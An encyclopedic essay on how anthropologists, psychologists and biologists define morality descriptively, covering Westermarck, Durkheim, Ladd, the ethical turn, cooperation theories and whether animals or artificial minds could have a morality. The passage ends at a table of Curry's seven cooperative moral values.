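# Descriptive definitions of morality, and whether animals and artificial minds can have one

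## Describing a morality without endorsing it

In the descriptive sense, a morality is the code or values that a group or individual in fact holds or practises, justified or not. The normative sense refers to the code that would be correct or justified, even if no one held it. Anthropologists, psychologists and biologists work mostly with the descriptive sense. They report what the members of a community condemn, admire, punish and teach, and leave the question of who is right to moral philosophers. They still need a definition, because only some of a community's many rules and habits belong to its morality. The choice of definition matters most for cases unlike the familiar human ones, such as chimpanzees, fish and, more recently, artificial systems.

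*The Definition of Morality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines morality in the normative sense as the code that all rational people would endorse under specified conditions. Those conditions may never have held, so perhaps no society or person has ever endorsed morality in this sense. The entry compares "morality" to "food", which can mean whatever people regard as food, including some things with no nutritional value and excluding many things they could digest. "Food" can also mean what people would regard as food if they were rational and fully informed. Someone recording a village's diet needs the first meaning, even if the diet is poor.

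The historian Claudia Koonz (2003) argues in *The Nazi Conscience* that her title is not a contradiction in terms, because the perpetrators of genocide had a strong sense of right and wrong, built on civic values that exalted their own ethnic community and denounced outsiders. This was a morality in the descriptive sense, and calling it one does not make it any less indefensible in the normative sense. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, took Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, as one of his cases, and explained that by "a bad morality" he could mean only one "whose principles I deeply disapprove of". The phrase makes sense only if "morality" is neutral, like "law" in "a bad law".

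Some philosophers hold that a code too far from the correct one does not count as a morality even descriptively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry allows for this view and adds that every society would still plausibly have a morality, though many of these moralities, perhaps all, would be defective. The view is awkward for empirical work, since researchers would have to settle which code is correct before they could record anyone's morality.

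Popular talk of "moral animals" has the same ambiguity. When a three-year-old boy fell into the gorilla enclosure at Brookfield Zoo in Illinois, a gorilla named Binti Jua cradled him and kept the other gorillas away until keepers could reach him. The American Legion gave her a medal, which is a normative verdict. Whether gorillas hold any values is a descriptive question, and they could hold values without being admirable. *Animal Normativity* (2026), also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes this point: "moral creatures needn't be nice or good".

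### Law, religion and etiquette

The simplest descriptive definition, that a group's morality is whatever code the group follows, is too broad because it also covers law and religion. Law differs from morality in having explicit written rules, set penalties, and officials who interpret the rules and apply the penalties. Religion guides conduct but also includes stories, usually about supernatural beings, that explain or justify what it requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even small societies without writing sometimes distinguish law, religion and morality. People also criticise laws and religious practices on moral grounds, which they could hardly do if the three were the same.

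Etiquette is harder to separate from morality because it shares many of the features that philosophers have wanted to reserve for morality. One such feature is that moral rules bind people whatever their own aims are. But the rule that one holds the fork in the left hand also applies to people who don't care about holding it correctly. Another proposed feature is that moral rules hold for everyone everywhere. Rebekka Hufendiek (2025), in *Questioning origins*, answers with the case of an English colonist who, thousands of miles from England, still tells "the gentleman" from "the savage" by a lapse in dress. His dress code is still etiquette, even though he applies it to the whole world.

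A more promising idea is that a society's morality is its most important code. This definition accommodates societies that rank purity, loyalty, or obedience to certain people above avoiding harm. But large, mixed societies may have no single code that everyone treats as most important. The definition then has to apply to smaller groups or to individuals, and a person who belongs to both a nation and a church may live under two conflicting moralities. According to the encyclopedia, all moralities share very little content beyond some concern with not harming certain people.

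An observer also cannot tell moral rules from customs by looking only at the acts they govern. In *Reply to Dahl*, Giner-Sorolla, Myers and Rottman (2023) describe a man in twentieth-century Spain, a member of a radical left party, who keeps his hat on while the Eucharist passes in a procession. If the onlookers see this as mere eccentricity, he has broken a custom about hats, but if they see it as an affront to God and to the Church, he has committed a moral offence in their eyes, whatever anyone else thinks of it.

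Psychologists place morality within a larger category. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, call this category "normativity" and also include in it conventional, religious and prudential concerns (concerns about one's own good). A definition of morality has to distinguish moral concerns from the others in the category.

### Dahl's four requirements

In *What We Do When We Define Morality*, the developmental psychologist Audun Dahl (2023) set out four requirements that such a definition should meet if scientists are to use it.

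A descriptive definition of morality should be technical: well defined and easy to apply, but close enough to ordinary usage that people can recognise the subject. Scientists already treat other words this way. Zoologists, for example, do not follow the popular sense of "fish", still recorded in dictionaries, that includes whales. The rival approach counts as moral whatever people call "moral". *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality* gives two reasons against it: any belief becomes moral as soon as some person or culture applies the label, and when two researchers disagree, nobody can tell whether they differ about the facts or only about the word. The approach is also difficult to apply to animals, because researchers cannot ask them what they call moral.

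Dahl argues that a definition of morality should be *psychological*, picking out psychological characteristics that are common enough to study, and *descriptive* (Dahl uses "empirical" in the abstract), so that researchers can apply it without first taking a moral position. Dahl does think psychologists lack special tools for finding truths about right and wrong, but does not deny that such truths exist. Psychologists can no more prove that people ought to give a tenth of their income to charity than biologists can prove that we ought to modify human embryos.

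Finally, a definition should be *distinctive*, separating moral attitudes from other attitudes about what one should do. Defining morality as "whatever code a group follows" fails this requirement outright.

Dahl's own definition centers on obligatory concerns with others' welfare, rights, fairness and justice, but he does not claim that it is the only correct one. The requirements do not depend on this definition, and critics have objected to them separately.

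Giner-Sorolla and colleagues doubt that researchers need a general definition of morality. Suppose a psychologist thinks that disgust makes people readier to punish unusual sexual behaviour. That theory is true or false whether or not anyone calls the disgust, the behaviour or the punishment "moral". They also worry that a definition fixed too early will lead researchers to overlook things that ordinary people treat as moral, such as judgements of character or food taboos. This seems right for much everyday psychological research. But they grant that a claim about *all* moral judgements, or all attitudes with a moral basis, depends on what "moral" covers. Whether some group of creatures has a morality also depends on what the word means, so answering that question requires a definition first.

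Hufendiek argues that no uncontroversial, purely descriptive concept of morality is currently available, and that choosing any concept of morality means taking on ethical or metaethical assumptions. She compares two accounts of how morality evolved. The philosopher Patricia Churchland traces it to the care that mammals came to feel for family and friends. Philip Kitcher, also a philosopher, accepts that this care evolved but considers it a precursor to morality, which he thinks began later, when people started using rules to correct failures of altruism. Churchland and Kitcher largely agree about what happened in prehistory but disagree about which step made our ancestors moral, and the fossil record cannot settle that disagreement.

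Hufendiek's argument leaves intact the distinction between describing a code and endorsing it. Koonz can report what the perpetrators believed without sharing their beliefs. But Hufendiek shows that judgement enters one step earlier, when the researcher decides which features of a code make it a moral one. She wants researchers to state those assumptions openly so that others can dispute them, which is close to what Dahl wants from explicit definitions.

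### Behaviour, code and psychology

Dahl's psychological requirement suits a psychologist. An anthropologist might prefer a definition based on shared rules, and a biologist one based on observable animal behaviour. According to H. Clark Barrett's *Morality* (2026), one of the field's key questions is whether morality is fundamentally a product of individual psychology or of social interaction. So before comparing definitions, it helps to know whether each one defines observed behaviour, a code that members of a group share, or the psychology behind the behaviour and the code.

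A person's behaviour can conflict with the moral code he accepts. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim, a runaway slave, to escape. Huck has absorbed the code of the slaveholding South and believes he will go to hell for this wicked act. A critic in VQR, an American literary quarterly, observes that even as he decides to free Jim he "remains convinced that slavery is right and he is wrong". Someone who saw only his behaviour would credit him with a moral objection to slavery, which his code contradicts. Explaining why he acts as he does requires looking at his psychology, where Bennett finds sympathy in conflict with a bad morality. Whole groups can show a similar gap, since people may sincerely teach a rule that most of them break.

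Most writers on animal morality assume that behaviour alone does not make a creature moral, so a mindless automaton could not be moral however helpful its movements. But observers have only behaviour to go on. In a 1964 experiment, rhesus monkeys went hungry after learning that taking food gave another monkey an electric shock. They may have cared about the other monkey, or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on animals points out, they may have found its reaction to the shock more unpleasant than their own hunger.

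*Biological altruism* is behaviour that raises another's reproductive success at a cost to one's own, regardless of motive. *Psychological altruism* is helping another for that other's sake, regardless of the effect on reproduction. A parent that tends its young out of concern for them is psychologically altruistic, but biologists would not call the behaviour altruistic because it also furthers the parent's own reproduction. An animal can also benefit another at a reproductive cost to itself without caring about the other animal. The reproductive cost of a behaviour therefore doesn't show whether it was motivated by kindness.

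A *moral agent* is a being that others can properly hold responsible, and praise or blame, for what it does. Causing harm is not enough, as accidents show. A *moral patient* is a being whose treatment matters morally, whether or not it is an agent. Philosophers have traditionally regarded young children as patients who are not yet agents, because they understand too little of what their actions mean. *Artificial Persons* (2026), a paper on whether artificial systems could be persons, draws the same contrast between the capacities that distinguish persons as moral agents and those they share with animals as moral patients.

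Knowing whether a group's members are moral agents or moral patients does not tell us whether the group has a morality in the descriptive sense. One can record a group's values without deciding whether its members deserve blame, and a creature that can suffer may be a moral patient even if it lives alone and follows no code.

### An unknown colony

Suppose observers find a colony of agents and cannot tell whether they are animals, machines or something else. The observers cannot question the agents and can only watch them, which they do for a long time.

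When a member of the group finds food, it calls, and the others come and eat. When a member eats without calling, the others drive it off. Newcomers do not call at first, but they start to after a while among the others. Members that find food still call even after all the original members have died or left and new ones have replaced them.

The part about driving off has a counterpart in nature. Cleaner wrasses are reef fish that eat the parasites off larger "client" fish. They prefer the clients' mucus, but eating it harms the client. Clients may punish a cleaner that eats mucus, and male cleaners chase away females that do.

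The observers can be fairly confident about the behaviour. It shows some *persistence*, meaning that the pattern survives change, but so far they have seen only the group's members change. Nobody has altered the food supply or made calling dangerous. A philosopher looking for normative regularities, patterns of conformity that a community maintains by its own efforts, would already find much of interest here.

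It is less certain that the colony has a code. The observers may write "call before you eat" in their notebook, but the wording is theirs, and they do not know whether anything in the colony corresponds to it. Even if something does, it might be closer to table manners than to morality. A dining club could have a custom of waiting until everyone has a plate. Its members throw out anyone who starts early, new members soon learn to wait, and the custom has long outlived the founders. Notes on the club would look much like the notes on the colony, but few people would call the custom the club's morality.

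The observers know almost nothing about the psychology behind this behavior. A finder may call because it wants the others to eat, or because food triggers the call automatically. Those who drive off a silent eater may resent a cheat, or they may react to any silent eater as they would to a stranger. The observers have not recorded whether those who drive it off are hungry or are bystanders who have lost nothing. They also cannot say whether calling is biologically altruistic, because they have not counted offspring, and a caller may gain more from the safety of a crowd than it loses in food.

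The observers could watch the colony for another generation without getting any closer to knowing whether it has a morality, unless they first decided what would count as one.

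## How anthropologists identify the morality of a people

Unlike the observers of the colony, anthropologists who live among an unfamiliar people can ask why a neighbour is angry, listen to the gossip afterwards and find out whether they guessed right. They still have to decide which quarrels and rules belong to the people's morality, and they have disagreed about how to do this for more than a century. Some looked for a kind of emotion, some for rules backed by penalties, and some for whatever a society approves of. More recent work starts from how people try to live well, which includes much that no rule covers.

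### Westermarck's moral emotions

In *Ethical Relativity* (1932), the Finnish anthropologist and philosopher Edward Westermarck argued that moral judgements are based on emotions. He described moral disapproval as a kind of resentment, related to anger and revenge, and moral approval as a friendly feeling towards someone who has caused pleasure, related to gratitude. In his view, people who call murder wrong are generalising from a tendency to feel disapproval of it.

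Not all anger is moral, though. A man who has lost at cards may be as annoyed with himself as a man who has cheated, but only the cheat's annoyance is remorse. Westermarck distinguishes moral emotions from nonmoral ones by their disinterestedness and impartiality. An emotion is disinterested if it does not depend on how the act affects the person who feels it, and impartial if it does not depend on whether the people involved are friends or enemies. Both can be tested by imagining that the judge had different ties to the people involved, while their relationship to each other stayed the same. If a man condemns his cousin's killer, his disapproval is moral rather than a grudge only if he would still condemn the killing had the victim been a stranger to him or the killer his friend.

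Westermarck's standard of impartiality for moral judgments is low, and a stricter one would leave few moralities to describe. A tribesman may condemn the killing of a fellow member and praise the killing of an outsider. He plainly favours his own side, and he doesn't think that members of every tribe should spare their own and kill others. Westermarck still counts his blame and praise as moral, because the tribesman is not aware of any partiality.

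These features come from custom, which Westermarck thinks was the only moral rule that early societies had. Custom binds everyone alike, and a breach is equally wrong whether or not it affects me. The customs may still be thoroughly unfair. Powerful men may introduce a rule for their own benefit, and it becomes a moral rule once people forget why it was introduced. Westermarck cites, for example, an old report that among the Rejang of Sumatra, a man without property or family did not consider his life equal in value to a rich man's. But a critic whose disapproval is disinterested is also making a moral judgment, even if everyone else in the society disagrees.

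Disinterested resentment has sources besides the obvious one, sympathy with a victim. People become angry because others around them are, as in a crowd, often without asking what happened. They also dislike what is strange to them and come to think it wrong. Westermarck can therefore treat the condemnation of a harmless act as a moral judgment, which is harder to do under Dahl's narrower definition.

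The imagined change separates moral disapproval from grudges better than it separates it from etiquette. Someone strict about table manners would wince at a fork in the wrong hand no matter who held it. Westermarck could answer that a wince lacks the resentment found in moral disapproval, which includes some desire to make the offender suffer. But people have felt real hostility over table manners too, so the difference is only one of degree.

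Westermarck thought that other animals have part of what morality needs. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had seen that when a man punished one of his chimpanzees, a small, weak ape would run up, try to hold the man's arm and finally start hitting him. The small ape resented an injury to another. Westermarck, however, traces such resentment to affection for the victim, so it may fail the test of impartiality if the chimpanzee defends only its companions.

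### Rules, sanctions and approved habits

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim thought that the study of morality should not start with feelings. *The Essence of Morals* (1952), a history of the rivalry between his school and Westermarck's, gives his best-known formula, that an act is criminal because it offends the common conscience, and not the other way around. The article explains that, for Durkheim, the urge to retaliate is not moral in itself. Morality begins with the sanction, the penalty or public condemnation that backs a rule. Children absorb this pressure from infancy and later feel it as duty. A private conscience carries moral authority only if a community supports it, but almost any community will do. The article cites Nicole, a seventeenth-century French moralist, who pointed out that thieves and pirates also had moral laws and duties to one another.

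Durkheim thought moral rules bind people partly through fear of penalties and partly because people experience the rules as sacred. According to the anthropologist James Laidlaw's entry on ethics in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, Durkheim adopted much of Immanuel Kant's account of the moral law but replaced the divine legislator with society. Rules become sacred in ritual, where people feel most directly that society is greater than themselves. This sacredness distinguishes a moral rule from a robber's demand, which can also carry a penalty.

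Durkheim's definition appeals to fieldworkers because they can observe sanctions, but it leaves out whatever people admire without requiring. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger has followed no rule, and people who don't donate aren't punished. Durkheim accepted this result and held that it was against all method to put obligatory acts and admired acts under one heading. *The Essence of Morals* reports Westermarck's reply that "goodness" and "virtue" refer to no rule at all and that people have always applied them to moral qualities. Westermarck is clearly right about ordinary usage. Durkheim could say that science need not follow usage, but he would then have to explain why he calls obligatory acts "morality" when "obligation" would do.

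Durkheim had the better argument about method. He reviewed Westermarck's *The Origin and Development of the Moral Ideas* (1906–08), which Westermarck's 1932 book largely restates, according to *Westermarck's Ethical Relativism*. Durkheim complained that Westermarck supported each proposition with examples from very different societies. He argued that to understand why a moral rule varies, one must study it in the society that produced it, and most twentieth-century anthropologists did so.

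In the United States, Ruth Benedict reached a similar view. She wrote in *Anthropology and the Abnormal* (1934) that morality "is a convenient term for socially approved habits". She claimed that people prefer to call a thing "morally good" rather than "habitual", but that historically the two phrases are synonymous.

Ruth Benedict's most striking evidence came from the Kwakiutl of the Northwest Coast, who treated a death in the family as an insult, even when the cause was illness or accident. A chief's sister and her daughter travelled to Victoria and never came back, perhaps because their boat capsized. The chief asked his warriors whether he or someone else should mourn. They found seven men and two children asleep, none of whom had anything to do with the loss, and killed them. "They felt good" when they got home that evening. In another version of the practice, a chief whose son had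 died would visit a neighbouring chief, tell him that he was to go with the dead prince, and kill him. The Kwakiutl considered this noble because he had not let the insult defeat him.

It is not clear that Benedict is describing a morality here. The raid restored a chief's standing, so it could be a matter of honour or prestige instead. The phrase "socially approved habits" doesn't settle which, because societies also approve of good canoe-building. Dissent is another problem for this definition. Benedict recognises that some people on the Northwest Coast must have found the practice repugnant, and classes them as that culture's abnormal individuals. Westermarck would ask whether their repugnance was disinterested and, if it was, would credit them with a moral view of their own. If "morally good" meant "habitual", a Kwakiutl who thought the raids wrong would be contradicting himself, but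 he seems only to be disagreeing with his neighbours.

Laidlaw's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology criticises both traditions more broadly for explaining how people come to follow rules while largely neglecting people who doubt the rules, face two demands they cannot both meet, or aspire to something better than their neighbours expect. Marxist anthropologists asked why subordinate groups obey rules that work against them, or looked for rival values in their resistance, but still treated morality as something that defines and enforces group membership.

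### Edel's complaint and Ladd's criteria

In 1962 the philosopher Abraham Edel complained that anthropologists took morality for granted, invoking it at will without explaining or analysing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he warned of "merging the morality concept with social control concepts". Social control covers every means by which a group keeps its members in line, and much of it has no moral content. A landlord can control tenants by threatening eviction, and a tax office controls even people who think the tax unjust. A person may also feel morally bound without any social control, for example by a promise that nobody else knows about and nobody could enforce.

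Anthropologists had still written about morality, but under other headings, such as kinship, religion and witchcraft. In his 1937 book on the Azande of central Africa, E. E. Evans-Pritchard hardly discussed morality as a subject, but he remarked that the Azande phrase for "it is witchcraft" could often be translated simply as "it is bad". A reader can learn a good deal about Azande morality from the book, but not how to tell what falls outside it.

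Three years before his complaint, Edel had written *Anthropology and Ethics* (1959) with his wife, the anthropologist May Edel. One chapter is titled "The Mark of the Moral". Others take up problems that every society faces, including motherhood, incest, aggression within the group and the distribution of goods, so that readers can compare how different peoples treat the same problem. Kapferer and Gold, in *Moral Anthropology* (2018), describe the book as a timid exploration that long had little consequence for anthropology.

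John Ladd, another philosopher, had gone further by doing the fieldwork himself. *The Structure of a Moral Code* (1957) sets out his general theory of what a moral code is and applies it to the Navajo of the American Southwest. He wanted to show that an outsider could describe another society's code with scientific rigour. He also printed his complete field notes, so readers can compare his reconstruction with what his informants told him.

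Ladd identifies a people's moral code from what they say one should do and how they defend it. He counts a prescription as moral if people claim authority for it, meaning that they give it priority over other considerations and regard it as justified rather than as somebody's arbitrary wish. These criteria leave the code's subject matter open, which is useful in the Navajo case. Ladd concluded that his informants gave largely prudential reasons. On their reasoning, a man should help his neighbours and avoid stealing because otherwise he will suffer for it himself. Much of this code would not count as moral under a definition that requires concern for others, but it does under Ladd's criteria.

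A few informants' answers to a philosopher's questions may show only how they talk to philosophers, rather than their people's moral code. A morality may also have no clear statement anywhere. *Navajo Morals and Myths, Ethics and Ethicists* (2015) recalls a Western observer who, more than a century ago, recognised that the Navajo had an effective morality but could not find where they expressed it, except in myths full of contradictory behaviour. It also describes how scholars spent much of the twentieth century trying to outline that morality. The observer evidently had some idea of morality in mind before finding any code, probably from watching how people treated one another.

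### The ethical turn

Around 2000, several anthropologists began to treat ethics as a subject in its own right. Laidlaw and Michael Lambek were among the first to argue for this change, which others soon called the "ethical turn". These anthropologists drew on Aristotle and modern virtue ethics, which ask what sort of character a person should have. They also drew on philosophers of ordinary language and on Michel Foucault's late studies of how people in the ancient world deliberately shaped themselves. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, they all recognize that there is more to the ethical side of social life than collective rules.

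Saba Mahmood's study of women in Cairo's Islamic piety movement shows what this adds. The women attended and taught religious classes, veiled, and worked at being pious until it came without effort. A list of rules would include veiling but omit that the women chose it as a way of changing themselves, and that someone who veiled only to avoid gossip would have misunderstood its purpose. Similarly, Caroline Humphrey found that people in Mongolia choose an exemplar, perhaps a teacher or a long-dead hero, and model themselves on that person. Two people with different exemplars may live under the same customs but hold themselves to different standards.

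The anthropologists of the ethical turn disagree about how much thinking morality requires. Jarrett Zigon uses "morality" for the unreflective dispositions with which people get through ordinary life. In his account, people reflect only during a "moral breakdown", such as an unexpected chance to cheat, and they do so to return to acting without thinking. Laidlaw bases ethics on the capacity to step back from one's conduct and change it. He points out that even someone who wants to lose the ability to disobey God must first choose that aim. Although Zigon wrote about people, his account would be much easier to extend to creatures that have habits but no theories.

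Lambek and Veena Das look for ethics in ordinary interaction. They think people can hardly act without applying shared criteria for what counts as doing a thing properly, and that these criteria already contain ethical judgements. Das describes Punjabi women in Old Delhi who thought it improper to trouble their husbands in the evening with the day's quarrels. The women knew when someone had got this wrong, though they had no stated principle about it.

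In *Ethical Life* (2016), Webb Keane tries to explain how things come to have ethical meaning. He borrows the idea of an affordance, an opportunity that a thing offers to whoever can use it, as a flat rock offers a seat. People's ability to read one another's intentions is an ethical affordance because it makes moral judgement possible without forcing anyone to judge. On the Indonesian island of Sumba, where Keane worked, people may take a damaged gift as a sign of bad intentions when a visitor would see an accident. Keane thinks his account also holds for the Urapmin of Papua New Guinea, who say that nobody can know what another person is thinking. He takes this as a rule about what one should discuss, since people who hold such doctrines read intentions perfectly well. When the Urapmin became Christians and had to confess their inner thoughts, they had things to say but found it hard to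 say them because they had been avoiding the subject.

### Klenk's objection and a reply

The philosopher Michael Klenk surveyed this work in 2019. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his conclusion that the work does "not readily allow a distinction between moral considerations and other normative considerations". By other normative considerations he meant prudential, aesthetic and epistemic ones (epistemic considerations are about what one should believe).

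For example, a violinist spends years training her hands until good tone comes without thought, and she models herself on a great player. She shapes herself, acquires dispositions and follows an exemplar, but all of this may be aesthetic. Someone who gives up sugar to live longer also works on himself, but for prudential reasons. Lambek's shared criteria don't single out morality either, since wine tasters have them too. Other anthropologists have raised a related worry about "ordinary ethics". The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology notes that if every human action is ethical, the ethical may once again become indistinguishable from the social. Edel's complaint would then apply again, with social interaction in place of social control.

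The question "what kind of person should one be?" is narrower than the objection assumes, which partly answers the objection. The violinist can fail as a violinist without thinking that she has failed as a person. If she does think so, perhaps because she believes she has wasted a gift from God, her playing has become a moral matter for her, and an anthropologist should record it as one. This answer helps with skills but not much with prudence, because many people think that looking after oneself is part of being a good person.

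Keane offers the best reply. He denies that ethical things must share a single property, and says that whatever unity ethics has in a given place comes from a social process. The fieldworker should then find out which distinctions people draw and how these affect their treatment and judgment of others, such as whether they excuse a clumsy man but shun a dishonest one, or whether they think a lazy man has harmed only himself. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues worried about defining morality too early, and that worry applies here, because anyone who had ruled out prudence at the start would have missed the Navajo code that Ladd described.

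The lack of a general boundary need not be a defect in an ethnography, but it is a problem when comparing peoples. To say that two peoples have different moralities, we need some reason to think that the distinctions each people draws are both about morality. Laidlaw appears to recognise this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doubts his colleagues' common assumption that altruism is the core of ethics, and asks which features the "morality system" of the modern West shares with those of other literate, agrarian civilisations. The encyclopedia describes this as very close to asking for a definition of morality in the descriptive sense. Oliver Curry's cross-cultural studies and experiments on moral judgement in different societies address similar questions with other methods. Keane's reply also depends on informants who can explain or at least display the distinctions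 they draw, so it helps less with creatures that nobody can interview.

### Persons who are not human

Anthropologists have recorded many cases of people dealing morally with beings that are not human. A. Irving Hallowell, who worked with the Ojibwa of the Berens River in Canada, introduced the phrase "other-than-human persons" in *Ojibwa Ontology, Behavior, and World View* (1960). These persons include the Thunder Birds and the beings whom the Ojibwa call "our grandfathers", who visit people in dreams and give them powers. The gift creates obligations, and a person who neglects them can expect to lose the powers. In one of Hallowell's stories, an old couple are sitting in a tent during a thunderstorm. After one clap, the man asks his wife whether she heard what was said, and she answers that she didn't catch it. Hallowell also asked an old man whether all the stones around them were alive,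 and after thinking for a long time the man said no, but some were.

Hallowell's Ojibwa saw these beings as parties to a moral relation, not only as moral patients, since in their view the grandfathers give, expect something back and take offence. Keane's *Animals, Robots, Gods* (2024) collects cases of people in moral relations with beings at or beyond the edge of the human, and argues that relations with new machines continue a very old practice. In Japan, for example, owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo have brought broken ones to a Buddhist temple, where priests hold funeral rites for them.

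The Ojibwa and Japanese cases show that a people's moral code can extend well beyond human beings, so an anthropologist who asked only how humans treat humans would miss part of it. The cases are evidence about the morality of the people involved, and do not show that thunder or an Aibo has a morality. To have one, a being must itself hold values or follow a code, and people can hold a funeral for a robot dog even if it does not do either.

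Westermarck defines resentment as directed at a living being, "or something taken for a living being". The emotion therefore depends on what the angry person believes about its target, and that belief may be false. Westermarck also notes that many societies have regularly punished animals. A court that tries a pig treats it as answerable for a wrong, whether or not the pig understands the trial.

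Describing a people's morality accurately can depend on understanding how they see their relation to animals. The philosopher Richard Brandt reported in *Hopi Ethics* (1954) that Hopi informants knew that chickens feel pain but did not count this as a reason against hurting them, and later philosophers took this as a case of deep moral disagreement. But Brandt also wrote that most Hopi thought it wrong to make anything suffer "if it has not done wrong", and that they ascribed intentions to animals. Some of what looked like indifference to pain may therefore have been punishment. If so, the Hopi and their visitors disagreed more about whether a chicken can deserve to suffer than about whether cruelty is wrong.

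The way people treat a being can also change it if, unlike a stone, it can learn. A dog that people scold and reward for years will behave differently from one they ignore, and might come to expect certain conduct from others. A being that people treat as a party to moral relations may therefore have learned something from them, but one has to look at the being to find out.

### The colony under these definitions

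The colony would easily count as having a morality under Benedict's definition, because calling before eating is a habit and the others' response to silent eaters looks like social disapproval. But the dining club would count as having one too, which is a reason to distrust that conclusion.

Durkheim's definition also seems to fit, since members drive off those who don't call, but this is a sanction only if it enforces a rule. Durkheim argued against Westermarck that if "marriage" means a regulated union, animals marry only in metaphor. He would want to know whether calling has any authority in the colony apart from the consequences of not calling. Ladd's criteria cannot be applied until someone finds discourse in which the agents claim such authority for calling.

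Westermarck would have the observers check whether well-fed members drive off a silent eater that has taken nothing from them, and whether they do so even when the offender is a close companion. If only hungry members react, or if members spare their companions, the colony has anger and perhaps nothing more. Following Keane's account, the observers could also compare healthy finders that stay silent with injured ones that cannot call. If the others drive both away, they are responding to the silence alone. If they drive away only the healthy ones, they may be responding to something like an intention, though they may also have learned that an injured member is no competition for food.

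## Morality defined by what it does for cooperation

Westermarck, Durkheim and Ladd looked for morality in what people feel, enforce or say. Many biologists and psychologists instead define a morality by what it does in a group, which is roughly to get individuals with partly conflicting interests to cooperate, much as one might define a heart as the organ that pumps blood. This definition is useful for studying creatures that cannot answer questions, since an observer can often see whether a group cooperates and what happens when cooperation stops.

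### The functional definitions

The biologist Richard Alexander argued in *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987) that moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity. Reciprocity is direct when I help you and you later help me, and indirect when someone else hears that I helped you and helps me because of my good reputation.

The psychologist Joshua Greene defines morality as the psychological adaptations that let otherwise selfish people gain from cooperating. In the definition quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt says moral systems include values, virtues, norms, institutions, technologies and evolved psychological mechanisms, which "work together to suppress or regulate self-interest and make cooperative societies possible". A lock on a village granary could therefore be part of a moral system under Haidt's definition but not under Greene's,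 which covers only what is in people's minds.

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry has developed the most detailed theory of this kind, which he calls "morality-as-cooperation". *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) describes morality as a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the recurring problems of cooperation in human social life.

Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, take the narrower view that morality is essentially fairness. They think it evolved because individuals had to compete for partners in joint ventures, and the best strategy was to treat others impartially and share burdens and benefits equally. Offering less meant losing partners, while offering more made an individual easy to exploit. On this view, a mother's devotion to her child may benefit both of them, but that alone would not make it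 moral.

### When helping pays

Any such theory has to explain how cooperation survives when individuals could gain by accepting help and giving none. Help between relatives is the simplest case. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that natural selection favours helping a relative when *rb* > *c*. Here *b* is the recipient's gain in reproductive success, *c* is the helper's loss, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the recipient carries the same gene through common descent.

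Suppose *b* is 10 and *c* is 2. For a full sibling (*r* = 1/2), *rb* is 5, so selection favours helping. For a niece or a half-brother (*r* = 1/4), *rb* is 2.5, which is just above *c*, so selection still favours helping. For a first cousin (*r* = 1/8), *rb* is 1.25, so selection works against helping. The helper doesn't need to calculate any of this or care about anyone.

Alexander's indirect reciprocity is another reason strangers help each other. Suppose everyone in a population helps strangers, except those they know to have refused help to others. Each person gives help once, losing 2, and receives it once, gaining 10, for a net gain of 8. Someone who never helps loses nothing and still gains 10 from any partner who does not know his record. If *q* is the chance that a partner knows it, he can expect 10(1 − *q*). A helper does better when 8 > 10(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* > 0.2. So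 a person gains more by refusing to help where people know the record of one stranger in ten, but not where gossip raises that to one in three. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund derived the general condition in 1998: *q* > *c*/*b*, where *c* is what the helper loses and *b* is what the recipient gains.

The condition explains how helping lasts once it is common, but not how it starts, since a lone helper among people who never help gets nothing back. The model also assumes that turning away someone known to refuse help doesn't damage a person's reputation. If onlookers thought badly of every refusal, then to protect their own reputations people would stop punishing refusers. Onlookers therefore need to know whom a person refused, and perhaps why, which is close to judging whether the refusal was justified.

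Baumard and colleagues base their account on people's freedom to leave a bad partner. *Free to choose* contrasts this "partner choice" with "partner control", in which people stay and retaliate. Suppose hunters work in pairs, and a strong hunter adds 12 kilos of meat to the catch and a weaker one adds 6. If they split their 18 kilos equally, the strong hunter gets 9, but he could get 12 by joining another strong hunter. The weaker hunter could get 6 with another weaker hunter, so he won't accept less. If changing partners is easy, they will settle on 12 and 6, in proportion to what each contributed. Debove, Baumard and André (2017) reached the same result in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, using computer simulations, a mathematical model and neural networks.

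André, Debove and colleagues (2022) later modelled how individuals trade off their immediate gain from an exchange against its effect on their reputation. The players in their model end up maximising a version of the Nash product, which multiplies the two parties' gains. When equals divide 20, for example, a split of 10 and 10 gives a product of 100, while 12 and 8 gives 96.

According to *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance*, however, a concern for reputation need not produce a taste for fairness. If a community thinks a third of the meat is enough for a low-born hunting partner, a high-born hunter who gives half loses meat without improving his reputation. Such a custom could well be part of the community's morality in the descriptive sense. Baumard and colleagues might answer that the hunters consider the division fair, given what they think each man's birth entitles him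 to. But then the definition depends on what people regard as fair rather than on what partner choice would favour.

### Curry's seven types

Curry starts from game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each party's result depends on what the others do. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Cooperation is possible in games that are not zero-sum, where both sides can come out ahead. There are many such games, and Curry matches seven of them to seven kinds of moral value. The last two columns of the table give results from the study of 60 societies described below.

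| Problem of cooperation | Moral value | Societies in which coders found it (of 60) | Paragraphs in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributing resources among kin | Family values | 47 | 214 |
| Coordinating for mutual advantage | Group loyalty | 44 | 127 |
| Exchanging favours without being cheated | Reciprocity | 43 | 151 |
| Settling conflicts by displays of strength | Bravery | 32 | 101 |
| Settling conflicts by giving way | Respect for superiors | 35 | 133 |
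| Dividing a disputed resource | Fairness | 9 | 17 |
| Recognising who had something first | Property rights | 54 | 218 |

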